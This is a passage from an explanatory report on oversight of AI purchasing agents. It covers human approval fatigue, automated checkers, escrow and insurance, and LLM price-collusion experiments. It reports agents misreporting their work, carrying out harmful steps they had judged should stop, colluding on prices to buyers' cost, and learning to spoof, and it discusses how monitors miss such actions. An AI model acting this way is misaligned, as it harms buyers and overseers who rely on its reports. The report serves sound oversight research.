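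Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A purchasing screen that lists a part number without describing the part would have the same fault.

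Experienced users tend to move from approving individual steps to watching the agent and interrupting it more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this shift in its summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20 to over 40 percent with experience, and the interruption rate from 5 to about 9 percent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts text from the study, cautions that some of these users may simply have been changing a default they didn't like. Interrupting works well for code, which a programmer can often restore, but with the sensor order, the manager might interrupt only after the agent had committed the £50,000.

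### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers have to plant bad requests to find out how many of them people refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts.

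The decline looks like fatigue, although the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a manager spending the firm's money. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even so, about six in seven testers approved a command they should have refused.

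Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher rate. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision.

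Some of what Yan counts as overreach is a matter of taste. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome it. Only seven let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling.

Another group in the same experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, the group blocked only about 40 percent of actions outside the task. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, so comparisons with other groups are less reliable than the figures for each group. The comparison still suggests that consumers who choose to be asked, as the Digital Fairness Act proposal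 would let them, may delay the decision without making a better one.

### Rare errors and trusted machines

Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers differed in many ways, but how often they saw a bad action probably matters a lot. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of scope, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a whole session. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

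If purchase orders work the same way, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent and the reviewer, who now sees few errors, catches 20 percent of them instead of 60. Out of 10,000 orders, the number of wrong ones approved still falls from 200 to 80. But the reviewer now stops only 20 wrong orders instead of 300, while reading just as many orders.

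People also defer to machines that are usually right, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

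An agent's request for approval is a recommendation. When a purchasing agent presents a supplier and a price with an "approve" button, it has already made the choice, and the manager has to find a reason to reverse it. People also pay little attention to warnings that seldom matter, such as the emails that went unread at Knight Capital in 2012.

### Do explanations help?

A firm could try to help its reviewers by showing them more of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with employees of a large technology firm and an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, one person's agent ordered a pizza with extras. The agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart contained two.

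The team then designed a display that listed the requirements of each task, the assumptions the agent had made, and links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used both this display and the old one to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong. People judged correctly 73 percent of the time with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, and took nearly four minutes per answer with either.

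Judging by the averages in the paper, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy improved only because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the old display. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old one. The display repeated the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick beside some requirements that the agent had failed to meet. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

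The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a modest benefit, but its results count against assuming that fuller explanations lead to better approvals. For the sensor order, a comparison made by ordinary software, such as "last order: part 4471; this order: part 4417", would probably help the manager more than the agent's summary of its reasons.

None of these experiments involved a professional buyer spending an employer's money. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field because most experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The manufacturer would have to measure what share of errors its own managers catch, rather than assume it is 14 percent or 60 percent.

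### How many cases can one reviewer decide?

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case can decide 240 cases in an eight-hour day. If a firm's agents propose 100,000 actions a day and its rules escalate 1 percent of them, reviewers receive 1,000 cases a day. Four reviewers would fall 40 cases further behind every day. Five could keep up, and each would have 80 minutes a day left for breaks, questions and difficult cases.

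If 100 of the 1,000 are difficult and need 20 minutes each, perhaps because the reviewer has to phone a supplier, the day's work rises from 2,000 to 3,800 minutes and the firm needs eight people.

| Time per case | Where the figure comes from | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Yan's participants | 3,600 | 0.3 |
| 2 minutes | Assumption | 240 | 4.2 |
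| 3.9 minutes | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, old display | about 124 | 8.1 |
| 20 minutes | Assumption, with a phone call | 24 | 41.7 |

A firm may not notice that it has too few reviewers, because people can clear almost any queue by spending less time on each case. The approval records would still look complete, with a name and a time beside every order. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long each request waits, how long it stays on screen and how many requests a reviewer approves per hour. When the load exceeds the limit, the firm can pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

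### Ben Green's critique

If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires human review may do harm. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of software used in public decisions. He says that people can't do what the policies expect of them, for reasons like those above, and concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool that it couldn't otherwise defend by pointing to the official who checks it, and the official gets the blame when the tool fails.

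Green proposes moving the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review both.

He was writing about governments, whose decisions people often can't escape, but the argument also applies to purchasing. A provider might advertise its agent as safe because "a human approves every order". If the production manager then approves 200 orders a day and misses a wrong one, the provider can say that the manager agreed to it, and the manufacturer bears the loss even though the approval didn't make the order any more likely to be right.

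Other writers accept most of the evidence but disagree about what follows from it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human reviewer may serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as taking responsibility or treating those affected with dignity, and that lawmakers should say which purposes they intend. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, writing in The Business Times (*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*), wants banks to find out which checkpoints catch real problems, but also accepts that some may be necessary for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

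A different reply is that agents need more human involvement than older software did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing before release leaves gaps, and that checking finished outputs also misses errors. On this view, people should supervise the agent while it works. That is a reasonable answer to Green for a few important tasks, but it requires more attention per task, and by the arithmetic above, people have little to spare.

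Green's demand for evidence is the most defensible position. A manager's signature can be worth having because it makes one person answerable for a £50,000 order, but the manufacturer should not then count it as protection against ordering the wrong part.

### Other ways to catch a wrong order

*Planted test cases* would give the manufacturer that evidence. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known bad outputs into the approval queue and measuring whether reviewers catch them. If the manufacturer plants 50 wrong orders over a few months and the manager refuses 30, the manager's true catch rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent. Planted errors also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays both to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert. The software must prevent any planted order that the manager approves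 from reaching a supplier. Planted errors resemble mistakes somebody has already thought of, so a high catch rate is only weak evidence that the manager would catch unfamiliar ones.

*Sampling after the fact* can't stop the orders it examines and would probably miss a single disastrous one, but it can reveal a fault that repeats. If an agent starts getting 1 percent of its orders wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong order. If the person checking notices only 60 percent of errors, the chance of finding one falls to 84 percent. At two minutes each, the 300 checks take ten hours, and they need not delay any purchase.

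A *cooling-off delay* holds an approved order for, say, an hour before the agent sends it. The delay helps catch errors only if somebody looks again or new information arrives, but it may help with hasty clicks. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer in a search like that of Wolfe and colleagues, and the extra misses for rare items largely disappeared. A manager who realises just after approving an order that the quantity was wrong could use the hour to cancel, but the delay wouldn't help a manager who never noticed a wrong part number.

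*Two-person approval* may catch fewer errors than two independent reviews would, because both reviewers read the same screen and each may rely on the other. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors and work independently, together they catch 84 percent. At Anthropic's 13.6 percent each, they would catch 25 percent. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with individuals in a later flight simulation and found that pairs were just as likely to miss what the computer missed and to follow its wrong advice. Giving the reviewers separate tasks should help. For example, the production manager could check the part while the finance department phones the supplier about the bank account.

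### Review by another AI system

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that the check had allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

The check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed those so that the agent couldn't persuade the checker to approve something. In a harder test, an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

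In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work had not asked it to overwrite the project's history. A checker for the purchasing agent could make the same mistake by treating "order the usual" as consent to whichever part the agent had picked.

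A model may also recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. *SEAM* (2026) compared models' answers when asked whether to stop at a harmful step with what they did when they reached that step as agents. Across five set-ups, the models answered "stop" for 62 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks, then carried out 16 to 68 percent of those tasks anyway. A separate check with the power to block would have prevented those actions. The comparison covers only harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how many harmless steps such a check would also have stopped.

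Automated review could also make human review easier by raising the share of bad cases in the queue. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily actions are wrong, and the check performs as the earlier version did. It would block about 830 wrong actions and 400 correct ones, so two thirds of the cases it passed to people would be wrong. People may still approve many of those cases, however. In one group in Yan's experiment, a model had already filtered out eight of the 18 actions, and seven of the remaining ten were out of scope. Participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time.

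Anthropic makes both the agent and the check it tested. Its results concern commands on a computer and may not apply to purchases, because a wrong purchase may look ordinary. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the £50,000 order, the manufacturer could run an automated check first and keep the manager's approval. The check would ideally use a model from a different provider than the agent's, since two copies of one model may misread "the usual" in the same way.

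### Escrow and insurance under the Agentic Risk Standard

The remaining alternative is to accept that some errors will get through and decide in advance who pays for them. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their users, in *Quantifying Trust*. The team includes researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two universities, and staff of companies that build payment systems for agents.

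ARS treats a job differently depending on what the user could lose. If an agent writes a report, the user can lose only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow, and the agent's provider receives it only after an evaluator confirms that the report meets the agreed terms.

Escrow for the fee isn't enough if the agent has to handle the user's money before anyone can check the result. In that case, an underwriter can cover specified failures in return for a premium, and may require the provider to put up collateral. In an example from the paper, a user, Andy, wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The provider charges a $2 fee and deposits $1 as collateral, and the underwriter charges a 20-cent premium. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter reimburses Andy up to a limit, and the provider may lose its deposit.

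When an assistant agent acts for a person, ARS also requires the assistant and either the person or the underwriter to sign before the money moves. The underwriter's approval can therefore replace the person's for that release, although a person still has to accept the cover and pay the premium. If the user declines the premium or the provider refuses the collateral, the job stops unless a person signs to accept the full risk.

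For the sensor order, escrow would hold the £50,000 until the sensors had arrived and passed inspection. This would protect the manufacturer if the supplier sent the wrong part, but not if the purchasing agent had ordered the wrong part. In that case the delivery would match the signed agreement, which is what ARS measures success against.

Insurance could cover the agent's mistake if the policy listed it. Using the approval threshold's invented figures, a 1 percent chance of losing £25,000, the premium would have to be at least £250. Insurance wouldn't catch wrong orders, but it would give the underwriter a reason to find out how often the agent errs and to charge more if it errs often. It could also make the manufacturer less careful. Hua and colleagues tested the design in a simulation, so we don't yet know how real underwriters would price such cover.

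Insurers may bring back human review as a condition of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects them to use certified standards to decide which agents to insure, and says they could have grounds to refuse a claim if a certificate has lapsed. If the policy required a manager to approve orders above £20,000, the manufacturer would need proof of approval for its claim to be paid, whether or not the manager had read the order.

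### Doubts among UK regulators

In *Renaissance at market speed*, a speech in February, the chief executive of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, told heads of trading that at market speed "you can't have a human approving every decision" (Rathi, 2026). He suggested looking at controls in stages: limits before an agent or algorithm acts, monitoring while it runs, and checks afterwards that its behaviour hasn't drifted. He added that a trading algorithm and a chatbot need different controls.

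Rathi (2026) still supports human oversight. In his June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, he said that accountability for regulated activities must stay clear and that firms should design agent systems with "the right human oversight". The two speeches are compatible if a named person answers for an agent's limits and results without approving each trade.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, described it as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

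Both regulators worried mainly about speed and volume, and neither cited evidence on how many errors people catch when they have enough time. For markets, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails such as circuit breakers and kill switches for faulty AI models. For payments, she left open how a person can securely consent to many transactions at once and who should bear the loss when one of them is wrong.

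## What can be missed when every single deal is recorded and approved?

Suppose the manufacturer's mandate for the sensor order is clear, the manager reads the order before approving it, and both firms keep signed records. The manufacturer may still pay too much if the sensor suppliers' sales agents have all learned not to undercut one another. No agent would have exceeded its mandate, and the manufacturer's running totals wouldn't reveal the problem because they cover only its own spending. Reid and colleagues warn of failures like this, which arise between agents and are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

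### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Sellers who fix prices usually have to talk to each other, which leaves evidence. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that software can get a similar result without communicating. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring and corrects the estimates as results come in. The programs competed repeatedly in a simulated market and consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, which is the price each seller would choose if it considered only the current round and took its rivals' prices as given.

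The high prices lasted because the programs had also learned to answer a price cut with temporary cuts of their own, then gradually raise prices again. In an invented example, two suppliers each sell 10,000 sensors a week at £5. Each sensor costs £4 to make, so each supplier earns £10,000 a week. If one cuts its price to £4.80 and sells 18,000, it earns £14,400 that week. But if the other responds and both charge £4.40 for the next three weeks, selling 10,000 each, they earn only £4,000 a week each. Over the four weeks, the supplier that cut its price first earns £26,400, instead of the £40,000 it would have earned if both had stayed at £5. After a few such rounds, a program will rate price cuts as unprofitable, though nobody told it to avoid them.

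Calvano and colleagues got the same result when they varied costs, demand and the number of sellers. Many economists still doubted it would happen in practice, because Q-learning needs long, costly training and is easy for competitors to exploit.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no record of which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in stations' pricing patterns. Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption by each brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

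Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If better demand prediction alone explained the rise, stations without competitors should have gained too. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same when one adopted the software and rose when both did. In a 2020 working paper, Assad estimated that rise at 28 percent, and the rise across all stations with competitors at 9 percent. Reid and colleagues cite a different figure, 36 percent, for markets with two or three stations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

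This is the best field evidence available, but it is indirect because the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not see how it chose prices. The study also doesn't show that any petrol company or software firm broke the law.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without first training in the market, so one of the doubts about Q-learning does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and its own earlier notes. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was software, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

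Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried. When the researchers warned the two sellers against actions that would undermine profitability, the sellers together earned almost as much as a single owner of both could have. Prices were lower when the researchers told them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with the profitability warning, using GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a monopoly price of 1.92 and a competitive price of 1.47, so buyers paid about 22 percent more than the competitive price.

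A merchant can't easily tell from an agent's instructions what it will charge. Fish and colleagues told some agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have made them give less weight to future price wars. But the average price hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Asking the model wouldn't help much either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

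Buyers' agents can do something similar. In repeated auctions, pairs of bidding agents made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense, when their instructions stressed that low bids mean low payments. They made 0.6 percent when the instructions stressed winning. Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a simulation with several products in which agents divided the market between them.

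### Does it happen in messier markets?

Collusion is easiest between two identical agents in a market that never changes. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made the sellers differ. They used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set each agent's "patience" by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
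|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on competitors' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

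The last result is the most useful for the manufacturer. If it asks five suppliers for quotes instead of two or three, it may regain most of the benefit of competition without having to detect anything. Using different models protects buyers less reliably. When a large model competed with a small one, the large model set a high price and the small one followed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the software around the model also affects prices. They simulated a market in which buyers always choose the cheapest seller, which strongly rewards undercutting. Most conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price, which counts against treating the 2020 result as a general law. Language-model agents kept prices high if they read the full price history and chose a price every round. Agents that received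 only summaries, and updated a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An investigator who had the supplier's model and prompt, but didn't know what price information the agent received or how often it updated its prices, could easily predict the wrong outcome.

The sensor market differs from all these simulations in ways that could make collusion harder: suppliers negotiate privately, new ones can enter, and people can overrule the software. But quotes stop being private if the purchasing agent, seeking a better price, tells one supplier that another has offered £4.90. This gives the sellers' agents the information they need to follow each other's prices. Sellers' agents may also be able to exchange messages, which the main experiments ruled out. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models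 that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. With complete message logs, an auditor could at least find such exchanges.

### Why each seller's records look innocent

Two suppliers can overcharge a buyer without either one's quotes looking high. In the invented table below, suppliers A and B each quote £4.80 for half the orders and £5.20 for the other half, and the manufacturer always takes the lower quote.

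| Order | A's quote | B's quote, if independent | Manufacturer pays | B's quote, if it moves with A's | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.80 | £4.80 | £4.80 | £4.80 | £4.80 |
| 2 | £4.80 | £5.20 | £4.80 | £4.80 | £4.80 |
| 3 | £5.20 | £4.80 | £4.80 | £5.20 | £5.20 |
| 4 | £5.20 | £5.20 | £5.20 | £5.20 | £5.20 |
| Average | £5.00 | £5.00 | £4.90 | £5.00 | £5.00 |

In both columns, B quotes the same two prices equally often and averages £5.00, so an auditor with B's complete records would have no reason to prefer one column to the other. But when B's quotes move with A's, the manufacturer loses the chance to buy from one supplier at a low price when the other's is high. This costs it an average of £1,000 per order of 10,000 sensors.

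Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove a version of this for auctions. If bidders' prices move together but each bidder's own prices look exactly as they would under competition, a test of one bidder's history flags a colluding bidder no more often than an honest one, however much data it uses. The proof assumes that whatever moves the bids together is new each round. If it lasts for several rounds, it also leaves a pattern in a single bidder's history.

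The manufacturer has an advantage here if it records the offers it refuses, because it then has both suppliers' quotes for its own orders. But four orders are too few to prove anything, and a firm that buys sensors a few times a year may never collect enough quotes.

### Many agents built on one model

Suppliers' quotes could move together just because their agents use the same model and read the same news. Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated auctions with 20 models, each given three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid that an auditor could explain from the order itself and compared what was left. The average correlation was 0.053 between agents with the same model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means moving exactly together. It was practically zero between agents with different models.

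A correlation of 0.053 would be hard to notice between two firms, but its effect adds up across many. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers use purchasing agents, each with a 10 percent chance of ordering sensors on a given day. If the agents decide independently, about 100 order, and the number typically varies by 9 or 10 above or below that. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.053, the typical variation is about 70. The supplier could get 170 orders one day and 30 the next, and might run out of stock or raise its prices, even though every order was reasonable and approved. Dividing the manufacturers equally among four unrelated models would reduce the variation to about 36. The correlation figure comes from auctions rather than orders, so this calculation illustrates how the effect grows with the number of firms and is not a forecast.

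Different models may also make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Spiro that found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the errors of three independently developed models on forecasting tasks. Using different providers may therefore do little to prevent purchasing agents from all overestimating a coming shortage.

All these results for language models come from simulations and tests. The cases observed in real markets involve other software, such as the petrol stations' pricing programs and the trading programs that sold together in the 2010 flash crash. None of the studies described here documents a market-wide event caused by language-model agents. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because firms don't have to disclose which model sets their prices. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such pricing systems were too new to have produced large-scale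 public data.

### What detection would need

An investigator first needs records from several sellers, matched by product and time and hidden from competitors. The records should also identify the model behind each agent. Otherwise, the investigator can't tell whether ten suppliers are making separate decisions or relying on the same model.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because costs may have risen. The investigator therefore needs to know what a competitive seller would have charged. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed a test that works on one seller's data. For each price the seller used, the test estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on those same occasions. The average of these missed gains is the seller's "calibrated regret". A competitive seller should have little regret, because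 it would already have moved to the more profitable price.

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 sensors a round at £5 each. Each costs £4 to make, so it earns £1,000. At £4.80 it would have sold 1,600 and earned £1,280, so its regret is £280 a round. If that continues for months, the auditor has reason to ask why the supplier never cut its price. But if the supplier claims that each sensor costs £4.60 to make, its profit appears to be £400 at £5 and only £320 at £4.80, so it shows no regret and passes.

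*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports this weakness in simulations of Q-learning sellers that had reached high prices. The audit caught the sellers when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but missed them when the auditor allowed for costs far above the true ones. The paper's version of the audit can also test sellers that never try certain prices, by assuming the worst about what those prices would have earned. Xu and colleagues argue that suppliers whose quotes merely move together would pass this audit too, because honest sellers also make some unexplained pricing errors. They support part of that argument only with simulations.

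An investigator might rerun an agent with one thing changed to test for prompt injection. The same method can also show what affects the agent's prices. Fish and colleagues returned their simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. Both tests also erased the agent's original notes, so the new sentence was not the only change, but the opposite results suggest that it mattered.

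An investigator could feed the supplier's sales agent a competitor's price cut and see whether the agent starts a price war and later raises its price again. Bichler and colleagues' results show that the supplier would have to hand over the agent's saved notes, price history and update schedule.

There are few figures on how accurately coordination can be detected from records. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, tests that compared pairs of bidders could detect coordination every time if it was strong enough and there was enough data. Detection was much harder in real markets. The team analysed 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where even the bidders they treated as honest often moved together. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, a test could flag only correlations above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the team cleaned the data. A correlation of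 0.053 would not be flagged, and a longer record would not lower the threshold.

A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate can still flag many honest suppliers. Forty suppliers form 780 pairs, so the test would flag about 39 pairs even if every supplier were honest. Such a flag could justify asking a supplier for its cost data, but not fining it.

### Who could act on a finding?

A competition authority that found agents colluding might not have a case. Hartline and colleagues explain that US law generally requires evidence of communication, and that under current legal theory collusion without communication isn't illegal. Two suppliers whose agents each learned to avoid price cuts may therefore have broken no law, even if a regulator could prove what the agents did.

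US authorities have stronger grounds to act when competitors share data. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and alleged that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. Keppo and colleagues say their experiment supports that approach, because prices fell when one seller had less data about the other. San Francisco went further and banned the use of such software to set rents, which also rules out programs that would have made landlords compete harder.

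The Justice Department has also warned firms not to blame their software. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, department official Daniel Glad said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning gives a supplier a reason to test its sales agent, but it doesn't settle whether high prices are illegal when an agent learned to charge them by itself.

Some authorities can act without proving that a firm broke the law. After a market investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can order changes in a market that isn't working well. It could, for example, stop suppliers from giving their agents live data on competitors' prices. These investigations take many months, and firms may replace their agents several times before one ends.

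US financial regulators are better placed because the Consolidated Audit Trail already gives them linked records. But linking takes days, so the records are more useful for explaining a sudden market fall than for stopping one.

### A proposal for four layers of oversight

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a faster, four-layer system for finance. Software beside each AI model would watch its behaviour and could restrict it within milliseconds. Each firm would combine the signals from all its models to detect when several fail together. Regulators would run their own agents on anonymised data from many firms, looking for collusion or instability that no firm could see alone. Independent auditors would check the other three layers.

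The paper's example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it doesn't intend to complete in order to move the price. In earlier simulations, trading programs told only to maximise profit learned to spoof by themselves. Researchers reduced spoofing by adding a second program that learned to recognise it, or by changing how the trading program learned. Kurshan and colleagues suggest where such tools would fit in their four layers. They only sketch this arrangement and don't test it, although they claim in the abstract that the example shows the layers stopping harmful behaviour in real time.

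The layer run by regulators is the proposal's main contribution, because only that layer could let them detect two firms' prices moving together while the firms are still trading. Regulators would still need a benchmark for competitive pricing and an acceptable rate of false alarms, and the paper gives neither. Aggregating each firm's data before sending it to regulators would protect trade secrets, but could remove the order-by-order timing that reveals coordination.

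Kurshan and colleagues would also let regulators send compulsory updates to the controls at every firm. If an update required thousands of trading agents to reduce risk, they might all sell at once. The paper recommends varied designs for the controls, which could reduce that danger, but a regulator would first need to test whether they do in a simulated market.

It isn't clear who would run the regulator's layer outside finance. Nobody licenses sensor suppliers or collects their quotes, so a competition authority would have to suspect a problem before it could demand the data that might reveal it.

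## What do these controls cost in speed and competitiveness?

Software that checks and records the purchasing agent's actions adds milliseconds to the sensor order, while waiting for the production manager's approval can add hours. The manufacturer also has to pay for storage, staff and compliance for both controls, even in a year when nothing goes wrong. A rival that skips these controls may answer faster and charge less.

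### Milliseconds for a check

Nian and colleagues report that checking an action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record of it adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. They took the figure from an earlier test of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe running 1,000 calls through the program one after another on a local set-up. The added delay was more than 14.7 milliseconds for 5 percent of calls and more than 23.1 milliseconds for 1 percent. A graph in the same paper gives slightly different values, with a median of 8.1 milliseconds.

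The timing covered extracting the text from each call, sending it to the checking server and back, classifying the risk and applying the rules. Yuan and colleagues don't list signing the record or adding it to the hash chain among the timed steps, so the figure may leave out some of the recording time. The test also avoided two common causes of delay, because the data had no distance to travel and the calls arrived one at a time, so none had to queue.

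Other prototypes suggest that signing and hashing add little delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured a median of about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) for its full set of protections, although about 1 percent of records took 30 milliseconds or more because the software periodically prepares an entry for a blockchain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured about 174 microseconds on a laptop for all its checks on a request with one tool call, but did not test performance under heavy load.

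Storing the record durably takes longer. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), writing an audit entry took 39 to 56 microseconds when the software kept it in memory, and a median of 6.34 milliseconds when a working product wrote it to a database. That median comes from only 20 writes. Adding it to the Aegis result would bring the delay to about 15 milliseconds.

A check that uses a language model takes 150 to 500 milliseconds, compared with about 0.2 milliseconds for a cryptographic check, according to *Authenticated Workflows* (2026). Ordinary software can check whether an order exceeds £20,000, but deciding whether a part fits the manager's request for "the usual" may need a model. The checks that could catch a misread instruction are therefore likely to be slow.

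### Trading races, checkouts and purchase orders

A delay of 8.3 milliseconds can be far too long in share trading. When the price of an index future changes, offers to trade related shares at the old price are out of date. Fast traders race to accept those offers before their owners cancel them, a practice called latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied these races on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. They used a record of every message between traders and the exchange, including failed attempts, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

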